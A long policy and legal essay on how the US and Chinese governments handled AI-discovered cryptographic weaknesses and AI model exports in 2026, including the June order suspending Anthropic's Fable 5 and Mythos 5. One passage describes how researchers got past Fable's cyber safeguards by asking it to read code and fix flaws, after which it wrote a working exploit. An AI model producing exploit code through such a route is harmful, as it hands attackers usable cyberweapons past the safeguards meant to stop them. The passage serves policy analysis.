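Within a few days in late 2026, AI companies published one set of cryptographic findings and officials announced that they were withholding another. The published findings concerned post-quantum cryptography, which was designed to replace RSA and similar systems because a large quantum computer could break them. The main American replacements rely on the difficulty of problems such as finding the point nearest to a given spot in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published results that an AI model had found, including a quantum attack on some lattice problems. The computation this attack needs grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had expected.

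Anthropic had given the results to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their group, CIRG, issued its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day of publication. It explains why the attack does not break the current standards. The attack would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions. Other results in the set strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure that the attack exploits. Cryptographers could learn which systems to worry about and which to trust more. They also expected others to improve the attack soon, so publication will help attackers as well as defenders.

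On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum systems. Officials did not name the affected algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels. The agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers.

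Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening the safeguards on their models to make it harder for users to find new attacks.

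Press reports describe stronger measures. An Axios article, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (reposted on the forum LessWrong by interstice, 2026), dates the private discussions to the summer and reports that the administration asked companies to pause this work, partly from fear that China would steal it. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic had paused such research in October and Google in November, and that OpenAI had paused too. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the NSA disputed these accounts.

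According to the same Reuters report, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at important findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* also describes possible limits on what commercial users could do with AI models. A compulsory first look would be much stricter than the 1981 review, which authors could ignore. Clearances normally go only to American citizens, so requiring them would also exclude many researchers at AI companies.

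### How much a withheld finding can still give away

IBM could fix DES before anyone used it and tell nobody why. The weaknesses of 2026 are in systems already in use worldwide, and their owners will not replace them without a reason. The government therefore had to announce that a problem existed to get it fixed, and the announcement gave outsiders information they could use.

Experts began guessing at the secret almost at once, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects several of their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, looked at which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove. He inferred that the secret might be a way to break common 256-bit elliptic curves, a popular alternative to RSA, without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, heard from a source that one such curve was broken. Matishak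 and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that operators could not yet upgrade. A foreign intelligence service could use the same guidance to decide where to point its own AI models. The guidance lists specific algorithms, so it gives readers more to work with than the missing papers Flyorov noticed in 1942.

Secrecy also harmed defenders. Soghoian says the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they talk. That leaves companies unsure whether they must replace a system next month or in 2030, and a rushed replacement can take important services down. A cryptographer who knew which algorithms were safe could save the companies using them a good deal of money. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, and Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI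 and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, both argue that open testing makes encryption stronger. Their argument is most convincing for systems that are easy to replace. If a weakness would let any capable attacker read bank traffic tomorrow, publishing the method before the banks have replaced their systems would do more harm than good.

Withholding the method therefore makes sense mainly to gain time for repairs, and that time may be short. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, apparently within months of each other, so a third laboratory with a similar model could probably do the same. The two companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, so they presumably do not expect a lead of sixteen years. Nobody can re-encrypt the copies of messages that foreign services have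 already recorded, so secrecy can only delay when someone reads them.

A wartime government would have another reason to keep quiet about an unpublished weakness. It could use the weakness to read the enemy's messages, and warning its own banks would also warn the enemy. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses and kept them for that purpose. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery is new is weak evidence against this, because he heard about it from the Americans and may not know what they knew before. During a war between the United States and China, each side would have to choose between using such a weakness and repairing it, and each would know that the other's AI might find it at any time.

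Classification would suit cryptographic findings better than it would suit most AI research. An attack on a cipher loses most of its value once the enemy learns of it and changes the cipher, whereas a better way to train a model still works after a rival has copied it. But the NSA can no longer restrict codebreaking by watching a small group of specialists. The general-purpose models that found these weaknesses also prove theorems and write software, so restricting cryptography would mean restricting who may use those models and for what.

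## The June 2026 US order against Anthropic and the legal powers available in a war

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government restricted who could use two of Anthropic's general-purpose AI models. It relied on an interpretation of export law that contradicted years of advice from its own officials, and it did this while the country was not at war with China. In a war, the government would have that precedent, several other legal powers and more sympathetic judges, but it would still find it hard to stop an American from publishing a paper.

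### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Three days later, officials spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

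At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Such letters privately notify one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. The Commerce Department had regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

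Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m. Americans had lost access to Fable too, although the order did not cover them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who said the technique allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

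Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. Less capable ones, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even one of its own small models, could write the same exploit.

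Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it tested, so Amazon or the government could have checked the results. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Based on the public evidence, the flaw looks too small to justify withdrawing the model.

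The flaw may not have been the only reason for the order. Lutnick's letter warned that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might obtain the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were worried about access to Mythos, which already had fewer safeguards. Anthropic's tests of Fable do not address that concern. Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

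Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the terms again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable came back the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

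Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. The White House's executive order of 2 June had only invited developers to let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, doubts that the arrangement is voluntary when a company that releases a model without the government's approval may receive a letter like Lutnick's. On the day Mythos became partly available again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Giving early access did not guarantee that a company would avoid such a letter, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable before its release.

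### Whether using a model is an export

To justify the order, Lutnick cited a rule that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in listed countries. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress from both parties also asked whether Commerce had skipped the public notice that the 2018 Act requires before the government controls an emerging technology.

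The government also had to explain what Anthropic was exporting. When someone in Toronto uses Fable, the model stays on a server and only the answer crosses the border. BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export as long as the user receives no code or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

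To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government needed the deemed-export rule, which applies to the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that a release must reveal the technology itself, and points out that a Fable user never sees the weights or the code. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's ability through distillation. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer it into something like the original source. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an ordinary conversation a controlled release.

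Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, based on what the model writes. Export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable wrote a foreign user a working attack on a power company, that answer might be an export. The argument would not cover a recipe or a translated letter. To ban all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

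The order therefore probably went beyond the law. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had negotiated instead of going to court. A company facing criminal penalties will usually obey an order before challenging it, so even an order of doubtful legality can work for as long as a government at war is likely to need it.

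In November BIS returned to controlling hardware, with a rule filed on the 16th and in force from the 19th. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies that may not buy advanced American chips from renting them in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with computing power equivalent to more than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence.

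This rule has a firmer legal basis than the June order, because chips physically cross borders and BIS has controlled them for years. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without abandoning it. The rule also deleted the entry for model weights from the export control list. That entry came from the January 2025 rule that BIS had stopped enforcing. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). At the end of November 2026, the regulations limited Chinese companies' ability to rent chips but no longer listed model weights.

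### Export rules and the exclusion for published work

In a war, BIS could quickly put weights back on the list. Mayer Brown mentions a holding category in which BIS could publish technical thresholds for models of concern. BIS could also make the change effective on the day of publication and take public comments afterward, as it did with the November rule.

Section 734.7 of the export regulations makes open publication harder to control. It excludes most information and software that the author has made available to the public without restricting who may pass it on. A paper in a library, a post on an open website and a talk at a conference open to any interested person all qualify. So does a manuscript sent to a foreign reviewer with the intention of publishing it. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion to defend Fable, but that seems doubtful,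 because the public could use the model but not get a copy of it. An open-weight model fits the exclusion much better.

The exclusion is part of a regulation, so BIS could narrow it without asking Congress. It already has exceptions for some encryption software and, since 2020, for computer files posted online that a machine can use directly to make the main part of a gun. Weights resemble those gun files in that a person can use them without understanding them. BIS could add a similar exception for the weights of advanced models and keep the exclusion for papers.

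Requiring an export licence for papers would be much more drastic. Export law lets Americans share information with each other freely, but foreigners can read anything on an open website, so the requirement would effectively ban publishing papers online. A court would probably treat it as censorship, whatever it was called.

Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A licence requirement is therefore of little use unless it comes before release, and an American one would not prevent a Chinese developer from publishing its own model.

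### Classification, contracts and the Defense Production Act

Officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or commissions, but in a war they could make far more AI research classifiable by funding it. A laboratory that accepted a contract to train a model for the military could have its methods, test results and weights classified under the contract's terms. Work it had already published would stay public, as would the work of anyone who declined such contracts.

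Classification also depends on whether the people with access obey the rules. Mark and Scher note that the government often disciplines employees who leak rather than prosecuting them, because a trial could reveal more secrets. The threat of losing a clearance, which is serious for an engineer on a military project, would not deter a graduate student who never had one.

The Invention Secrecy Act would add little, because an inventor who wanted to publish a training method could avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent.

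The Defense Production Act of 1950 would be more useful for pooling computing power and research than for keeping research secret. The president can use it to make companies fill defence orders before other orders and to allocate materials, services and facilities. For AI, this could mean moving computing time from commercial customers to a military training run. The government can also use the Act to demand information from industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to make companies report their largest training runs, a requirement that President Trump cancelled in January 2025. Another part of the Act protects companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate under an agreement the government has approved. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would want that protection before sharing research with one another.

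The Defense Production Act does not let the government forbid publication. It is also unsettled whether the government could use the Act to make a company hand over its weights or teach a rival its methods. The Act's definition of materials includes some technical information, but lawmakers were thinking of factories. To keep research secret, the government would have to use the Act to obtain the work and then classify the results.

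### Emergency economic powers and visas

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It is the basis for most American sanctions. In a war, the president could use it to stop American companies from selling AI services to anyone in China. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The Act would be a sounder basis for such a ban than export law, because the government would not have to show that a chatbot's answer is an export. But it deals with foreigners' transactions, so it would be a poor tool for controlling what Americans tell each other.

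Under the Berman Amendment, the president also may not use the Act to regulate the import or export of informational materials, such as books, films and news reports. Research papers clearly qualify. Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers also qualify. The argument is plausible for the answers, which are mostly text, but less plausible for Fable itself, a service that also writes and runs software. The exemption does not protect acts that the espionage laws forbid.

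A president could keep foreigners out of American conferences more simply by barring them from the country. Immigration law allows the president to suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose arrival would harm the country's interests, and the Supreme Court read that power broadly in 2018. An earlier case, decided in 1972, arose when the government refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American universities had invited to speak. The professors who had invited him argued that they had a First Amendment right to hear him in person, but the Court ruled for the government because officials had given a legitimate reason for the refusal.

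Visa rules would not stop foreign researchers from reading the papers and would do nothing about the many foreign citizens already working in American laboratories. The deemed-export rule could restrict what those researchers learn in private meetings, but only if BIS put the technology on its list. The June order showed the harm of moving quickly, since it shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of the models they worked on. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could exclude some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

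### The Pentagon Papers and the *Progressive* case

The rule against prior restraint would apply to any attempt to stop an American from publishing. American courts will often let the government punish someone for what they have published, but very rarely let it stop publication in advance. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931. The Court's main example of an exception was that the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

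The best-known test came during the Vietnam War. In June 1971 *The New York Times* began printing a classified Pentagon history of American decisions about the war, which a former official had copied. The government won a temporary order stopping publication. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not justified the ban, even though the country was at war and the history was classified. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that disclosure would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and he could not say that it would.

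The ruling protects publishers less than it may appear to. The six justices in the majority gave different reasons, and several stressed that Congress had never authorised courts to stop newspapers from publishing in this way. If Congress passed a law giving courts that power, the government might have a better chance of blocking publication.

The government had more success in 1979, at least for a few months. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which allows courts to block the disclosure of restricted data. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help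 a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner. He ordered the magazine not to print it.

The order failed to keep the information secret. Other people went looking for it, and in September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a programmer, that contained much of it. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court ruled on whether Warren had been right.

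An AI training method is more like Morland's article than the Pentagon history, because it is technical, may help an enemy build something, and may have been found without access to secret information. Warren stopped publication of Morland's article even though a country using it would still have needed bomb material and years of work. Using an AI method would take a data centre and months of work, so the harm would not be immediate either, but a wartime judge with a similar law might still block publication, especially if officials testified that the method would improve an enemy's weapons within weeks. However, someone else is much more likely to publish an AI method anyway, because AI has far more researchers than bomb design had in 1979.

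Mark and Scher expect academic papers to have the strongest protection and think courts might give less protection to research done for commercial purposes. That distinction would be awkward to apply, because university and company researchers often write papers together.

### Whether weights are speech

The government could more easily defend a ban on releasing weights if weights are not speech. Mark and Scher think they probably aren't. They liken weights to object code, to which the appeals court in the Bernstein encryption case did not extend its protection. They also compare a model to a skyscraper, which may express an architect's ideas though the law can still regulate its lift shafts and fire exits.

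They also give the best objection to their own view. A skyscraper's structure is separate from its appearance, but a language model's function is to produce language, so its working parts and its expressive parts may be the same. Readers also have rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda, even though the authors were abroad. Someone who wants to run a model at home could claim a similar right to receive it.

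Some researchers study how a model works by examining its weights directly, and others need the weights to check a published result. This is a good reason to protect the release of research models, but it hardly applies to a company that publishes weights to win customers.

Whether a model counts as speech may matter less than either side expects, because courts sometimes allow the government to restrict speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it. The court reasoned that the law targeted what the program did on a computer, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a model that helps people break into power stations. The government would then have to show that the ban served an important purpose and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban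 on the few most capable models would pass that test more easily than a ban on all models.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections in case they are. The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland, requiring the censor to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal and carry the burden of proof. Lutnick's letter included none of these protections. If the government blocked a release by letter, the developer would have to sue while its model went out of date.

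### What the government could stop at once

On the first day of a war, the government could stop foreigners from using closed American models by sending every leading company a letter like the one Anthropic received. It could halt new American open-weight releases almost as quickly by listing weights and narrowing the exclusion for published software. Developers would probably sue, but a judge would be reluctant to let them release the weights before ruling, because no one could take them back if the government won.

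The government could restrict conferences only through their foreign attendees. The president could immediately bar them from entering the country, and BIS could soon restrict private discussions of listed technology with those already in it. An American speaking about her own privately funded work at an open meeting would have nearly the same protection as if she had published it in a paper.

The government would need a new law from Congress to restrict the publication of papers, unless it had paid for the research on terms that let it control the results. Mark and Scher reach this conclusion partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Emergency powers might allow some restrictions without a new law in a real crisis, but no existing law makes privately funded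 AI research secret.

Congress can move fast in a war. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed a law that let him censor letters, cables and other messages between the United States and foreign countries. The domestic press followed a voluntary code. A similar law would be harder to apply today, because a preprint posted online reaches American and foreign readers at the same time, and the government could not censor it for one group without the other. Congress could instead create a category of restricted data for AI, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The courts would then have to decide the question that the *Progressive* case left open.

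Until they did, much would depend on who was willing to disobey. Anthropic complied within hours with an order it considered unjustified, since it had customers, government approvals and a planned stock market listing to protect. A student with a new training method and no contract to lose could post it first and risk prosecution.

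## China's controls on AI exports and on researchers' travel

China's government would face fewer legal obstacles than the US government in stopping companies from releasing weights or publishing research. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but drafted them so that Chinese companies could keep releasing open-weight models. The proposal would still give officials a licensing system that they could tighten quickly in a war.

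### What the October draft would ban or license

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The July 2025 version, available in English as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), bans the export of 23 technologies, none of them AI technologies. The banned technologies range from satellite encryption to the making of a traditional calligraphy paper.

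China first listed AI among its export-restricted technologies in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump issued an order against ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. The commerce ministry restricted exports of technology that uses data analysis to choose what each user sees, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. TikTok depends on such technology, so the Chinese government gained a say in any forced sale.

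On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three are in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing.

The draft would ban the export of 14 technologies across the three fields and require a licence to export 26 others. The ban would cover, for example, technology that uses AI to write malicious code and keep altering it, according to a ministry spokesperson interviewed in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It would also cover large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术*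 (2026).

Companies would need a licence to export technology that uses AI to find security flaws. Defenders need this technology as much as attackers do. Companies would also need a licence to export models with more than two trillion parameters, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The same would apply to designs of AI chips stacked in layers, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

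Two trillion parameters is about three times DeepSeek R1's total of 671 billion. A parameter count is easy to check, but it is a crude measure of what a model can do. A company could avoid applying for a licence by training a smaller model for longer, or by distilling a large model into a small one and exporting that.

### Registration before export

The draft did not immediately change what companies may export, but a registration rule took effect the same day. Until the ministries adopt a final version, a company must register on a government website before exporting any of the listed technologies. The rule also covers exports that were already under way. It applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes into foreign ownership or control. The ministry can extend the rule to other cases by issuing a notice.

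A Chinese start-up that wanted to license a listed model to a bank in Singapore would have to report who the bank is, what the bank will use the model for and how much the start-up expects to be paid. The start-up decides for itself whether its model is on the list. Officials say they want to gauge demand for such exports and guard against possible risks. The announcement does not require the start-up to wait for permission, but the reports give officials a record of who is sending which technology to whom, which they would need if they later wanted to stop the exports.

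On 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval, which is misleading, because the rule requires only registration and people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. The two companies completed registration within six days, even though the registration details include a recipient and a destination country, which a file that anyone may download does not have. The process seems to be a formality for well-known developers so far, but that is weak evidence of how officials would handle a model that worried them.

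The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted the draft by early December. Earlier revisions took longer. The ministries published one draft in December 2022 and adopted it a year later, with immediate effect, according to Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023). Another revision took from January to July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

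### How the draft treats open releases

A company would need a licence if restricted technology moved from China to another country. The ministry's explanation would apply to a model on the restricted list as follows.

| What happens to the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Its developer has already released it openly | Outside the controls |
| Its developer releases it openly for the first time | Licence, granted automatically |
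| A Chinese company installs it on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| A customer abroad installs it on its own servers | Licence |
| People abroad use it through an app, a website or their own software | Outside the controls |
| A light version runs on a user's own device | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson said that companies with automatic licences could export almost as soon as they filed. The ministry offered the same treatment to Chinese companies that have chips made abroad, do joint research using foreign resources, or help write international standards.

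In June, the US government took nearly the opposite approach, treating a foreigner's use of Anthropic's models as an export. China's approach is closer to the ordinary meaning of "export", but it would not stop an American developer from distilling a closed Chinese model.

The draft is less clear about new papers. It exempts methods that researchers have already published, but describing a restricted method for the first time would arguably count as exporting it. The ministry's examples of exports that would get automatic licences did not include papers. If authors had to apply for a licence before publishing, the system would be a compulsory version of the NSA's 1981 review of cryptography papers.

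### From the summer meetings to the draft

Officials had discussed much stricter measures a few months earlier. On 8 July Reuters reported, in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), that the commerce ministry had met leading companies over the past month, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). People familiar with the talks said the participants discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. One of them said officials had also talked about restricting who may invest in AI start-ups and making any leak of a company's AI technology an offence under the national security law.

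A law of that kind would come close to classifying privately funded AI research, which no existing American law does.

The government had already begun to keep AI companies from leaving. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China. It also investigated whether Manus and others that had moved abroad had broken export law. In May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed dividing open-source AI into levels. Developers would file a notice for basic tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China or not be released. An official journal of China's highest court published a summary of the proposal.

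American actions probably contributed. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws, and feared Washington would use it against China. The meetings also took place around the time of the American order against Mythos and Fable.

On 17 July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that some observers read too much into this line when they took it as a decision in favour of open weights. Xi next called for security and control, and the phrase about open source dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

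The following week, the Financial Times reported that officials were considering export controls on advanced models and chip designs, which supports this reading. Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* describes the report, which Reuters could not confirm. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that people in the industry had warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make Chinese companies less competitive abroad.

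The October draft gave the companies much of what they would have wanted. The ministry says it listened to the main companies beforehand, so their objections may have led to the automatic licences. But Xi had publicly favoured open source in July, so officials would have had trouble proposing a ban on it whatever the companies told them.

### Permission to travel

Export controls do little to stop researchers from sharing what they know when they travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported that government agencies had begun requiring leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The rule applies to people who do advanced work and whom officials consider strategically important. The report relies on anonymous sources.

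An approval requirement lets officials stop a researcher from taking a job abroad, and also from attending a conference or meeting a foreign co-author. It does not stop anyone from publishing. By the autumn, China was restricting the movement of its best researchers while still letting their employers give away finished models. Those priorities make sense if the aim is to stay competitive, because foreigners can already use a released model, but someone who helped train it could help them build the next one.

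China could lose some of the talent that the travel approvals are meant to keep. A young researcher who hopes to work abroad has a reason to avoid the most sensitive projects, or to leave before becoming important enough to need permission. Chinese companies also learn less from foreign colleagues if their best people stay at home.

### Why Beijing has favoured open weights

Webster describes several ways China benefits from open weights. Companies around the world have built Alibaba's Qwen models into their work, which spreads goodwill and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. Cheap, capable models also put pressure on American companies' prices, a welcome result for Chinese leaders who resent American limits on chip sales. Start-ups saw the attention DeepSeek won with R1 and hope that an open release will attract investors and staff.

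Open weights also help companies that are short of computing power. Chinese developers can't easily get enough advanced chips to train their next model and serve many customers at the same time. If they publish the weights, users can run the model on their own hardware.

Webster doubts the common suggestion that the Communist Party will eventually turn against open models because dissidents could use them. Chinese internet users have to verify their identities, and the platforms where they could reach a large audience are closely watched. Developers also train some political limits into the models before release. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, which few dissidents have.

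Webster takes the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests more seriously and thinks it could change Beijing's mind. It had not done so by August, when anyone could download DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster infers that officials did not find the risk of releasing them unacceptable. A joint American and British government assessment had rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models well behind the frontier.

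Others expect open releases to stop as that gap closes. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might "make the same calculation as the US" once its open models become nearly as dangerous as Mythos. Both Webster and Witzke think that cyber risk could end the releases. The October draft is consistent with both views, since officials kept open releases legal but put the largest models and AI tools for finding security flaws on a list of items that require a licence.

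### Which reasons a war would remove

These are peacetime calculations. A month before the draft appeared, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

In a war, companies in the United States, and probably in allied countries, would stop adopting new Chinese models because of sanctions or caution. Beijing would lose influence there whether or not it released the models. But in neutral countries, free Chinese models could become a more valuable diplomatic gift, especially if Washington had cut those countries off from closed American models.

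The shortage of computing power would get worse, because Chinese companies would probably lose access to the American chips they rent in third countries and the foreign factories that make some of the chips they design. They would then have even more reason to release weights that users can run on their own hardware. But the government could get much of this benefit by sharing weights only inside China, as the legal experts proposed for the most sensitive models. Chinese developers could then build on each other's work without helping foreigners. However, weights held by hundreds of companies would probably leak, even with severe penalties.

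Publicity would matter much less in wartime. The government could pay for AI development itself and direct researchers to the projects it cared about. Few foreign engineers would seek jobs at Chinese companies, and few foreigners would be allowed to invest in them.

In a war, China would have more reason for secrecy. Attackers could use an open model that is good at hacking to break into computers at Chinese power stations. American forces would gain little from it if they already had something better, but criminals and volunteer hackers might gain a lot. If the Chinese military used a version of an open model, enemy engineers could also study the public weights to find inputs that make the model fail, and the same inputs might work on the military version.

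A long war would therefore probably end open releases of the best Chinese models, which matters abroad because so many of the leading open models are Chinese. Beijing might still release older or smaller ones for neutral countries. Much would depend on how Chinese models compared with American ones when the war began. Beijing would have little to protect by withholding models that were well behind, but releasing models that were level or ahead would give an enemy something it did not have.

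### How little would have to change

Once the draft is in force, a company will have to apply for a licence to release a restricted model openly. The ministry could stop the release by no longer granting these licences automatically and either refusing the application or leaving it unanswered.

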